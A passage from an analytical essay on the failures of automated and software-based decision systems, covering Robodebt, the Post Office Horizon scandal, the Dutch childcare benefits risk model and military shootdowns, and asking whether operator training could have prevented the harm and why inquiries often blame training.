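Officials knew of the problem from the start. The royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the scheme would need new legislation, and that the proposal put to cabinet left this out. In 2017, a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, described the scheme's faults to the head of the department. The same year, a tribunal member ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but continued the scheme. Training on the limits of averaging would not have addressed its leaders' reluctance to give up the savings they had promised.

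**Horizon.** From 1999, the UK Post Office required sub-postmasters, who ran its branches, to use accounting software called Horizon. Bugs made it show shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make up the shortfalls and prosecuted many of them. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

Sub-postmasters often knew the figures were wrong. They told the helpline, disputed the amounts and sometimes paid the difference themselves. In terms of the five steps, they suspected an error but could not see the data that would prove it and had no authority to override the figure. The Post Office could treat a shortfall as a sub-postmaster's dishonesty or as a mistake in using the system. More training would have fitted the second explanation, but the fault was in the software.

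In 2013, a barrister advising the Post Office warned that its expert witness had failed to tell courts about known bugs in Horizon, its accounting system. The public inquiry's first report, in 2025, found that some senior people at the Post Office and Fujitsu, the supplier, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could produce false figures. The Post Office had nonetheless maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate. This was mainly a failure of honesty, but an organisation that denies a limitation in court is also unlikely to teach its staff about it.

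**The Dutch childcare benefits scandal.** The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. Unlike the other two cases, this one involved AI. From 2013, a self-learning model gave applications a risk score based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but could not see the reasons for them, so they could not tell whether an application was suspicious or had scored high only because the applicant was a foreigner.

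Training those officials about discrimination might have made some of them more careful, but it would not have changed the rule under which a small error, such as a missing signature, could force a family to repay a whole year's benefit. It also would not have stopped the fraud investigations in which officials treated entire groups of parents as suspects without using the model. In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

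The Institute on Governance found that opaque systems made it hard for operators and leaders to evaluate performance and identify failures. This fits the Dutch officials and the sub-postmasters, but it fits the leaders in these cases less well, because lawyers and staff had given them plain-language warnings that they could understand without knowing how the software worked.

### Failures of knowledge and other failures

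The table separates what people did not know from what would have stopped them acting without that knowledge. The last column is a judgement, because nobody can rerun these events with trained staff.

| Case | Failure of knowledge | Other failures | Could operator training have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patriot, 2003** | Tornado's attackers had not practised on false alarms | **Time:** about a minute to decide. **Authority:** doctrine favoured firing early | Possibly, with better communications and a new doctrine |
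| **USS Vincennes, 1988** | Supervisor misattributed a code. Officers did not check altitude | **Time:** under four minutes, during a gun battle | The wrong code, probably. The shootdown, uncertain |
| **Robert Williams, 2020** | Police treated a line-up as independent evidence | **Incentive:** an arrest was easier than further investigation | Probably, if it covered line-ups. A ban is safer |
| **West Midlands Police, 2025** | Staff did not verify a match. Chief did not know about Copilot | **Incentive:** the force favoured a ban | The false match, probably. The ban, probably not |
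| **Robodebt, 2015–19** | Little among those who had the legal advice | **Incentive:** promised savings. **Honesty:** cabinet did not see the advice | No |
| **Horizon, from 1999** | Sub-postmasters could not see the cause of shortfalls | **Authority:** they could not override the figures. **Honesty:** the Post Office denied faults | No |
| **Dutch benefits, to 2019** | Officials could not see the reasons for a score | **Authority:** harsh repayment rules. **Incentive:** pressure to find fraud | Some of it at most |

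Training looks most useful where an operator made a specific mistake that an instructor could have described in advance, such as leaving the gate over the airport or treating a line-up as new evidence. It looks least useful where leaders already had the information. Most cases fall in between, and in those, operators would have needed a rule, a better display or more time as well as training.

### Blaming training after the event

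These cases are a biased sample, because governments hold inquiries after disasters and rarely examine departments that had none. Finding poor training in eight of ten failures, for example, would not be evidence that poor training causes failures if 80% of all departments, including those where nothing goes wrong, train their staff poorly.

Inquiries can also miss the benefits of the behaviour they criticise. The Patriot crews' trust in their system led to the deaths of allied airmen, but it presumably also helped them engage all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, none of which caused damage or deaths. Training crews to hesitate might have saved the Tornado and let a missile through, but an inquiry into the Tornado alone would count only the first effect.

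The people who commission an inquiry decide how far up the chain of command it goes. The head of Central Command ordered the Vincennes investigation and appointed an officer from his own staff to lead it. The investigation did not focus on the decision to send an Aegis cruiser into a narrow strait with heavy airline traffic overhead. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs defended that decision in a single paragraph, arguing that no other American ship was as capable against Iran's Silkworm missiles. He may have been right, but the investigation examined the sailors' choices in far more detail than those of their superiors.

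When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for Aegis's reputation, but that the blame had fallen on its operators instead. The full report, however, recommended no discipline and proposed changes to the displays and identification equipment, which suggests that the design had contributed to the incident.

A finding of "lack of training" may be true, but it is also convenient for an organisation. It implies that the tool works if people use it properly and that a course will fix the problem, so senior staff don't have to explain why they bought the tool or ignored a warning. The finding can suit operators too, since those facing blame have good reason to say they weren't taught. The British board had specific evidence for it, because it could name what the Patriot crew's training had left out.

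An inquiry should therefore show three things before it blames training. First, someone knew about the limitation or could have discovered it, so an instructor could have taught it. Second, the operators did not already know about it. Third, people who had learned about it would probably have done better under the same conditions, including the same shortage of time.

The third is the hardest to show, but inquiries could test it. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs watched a partial reconstruction of the Vincennes shootdown at an Aegis mock-up in Virginia. The Navy could have put crews unfamiliar with the incident through the same seven minutes, after giving half of them practice at telling airliners from fighters. If both groups had fired equally often, the Navy would have learned that it needed to change something other than training.

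Such a reconstruction depends on good records. Several sailors sincerely remembered the airliner descending, and one recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft reached only after the missile had hit it. Without the tapes, investigators would have had consistent testimony about a descent that never happened. A department that does not record what its tool displayed, what the officer checked and when the officer decided will have to rely on similarly fallible memories.
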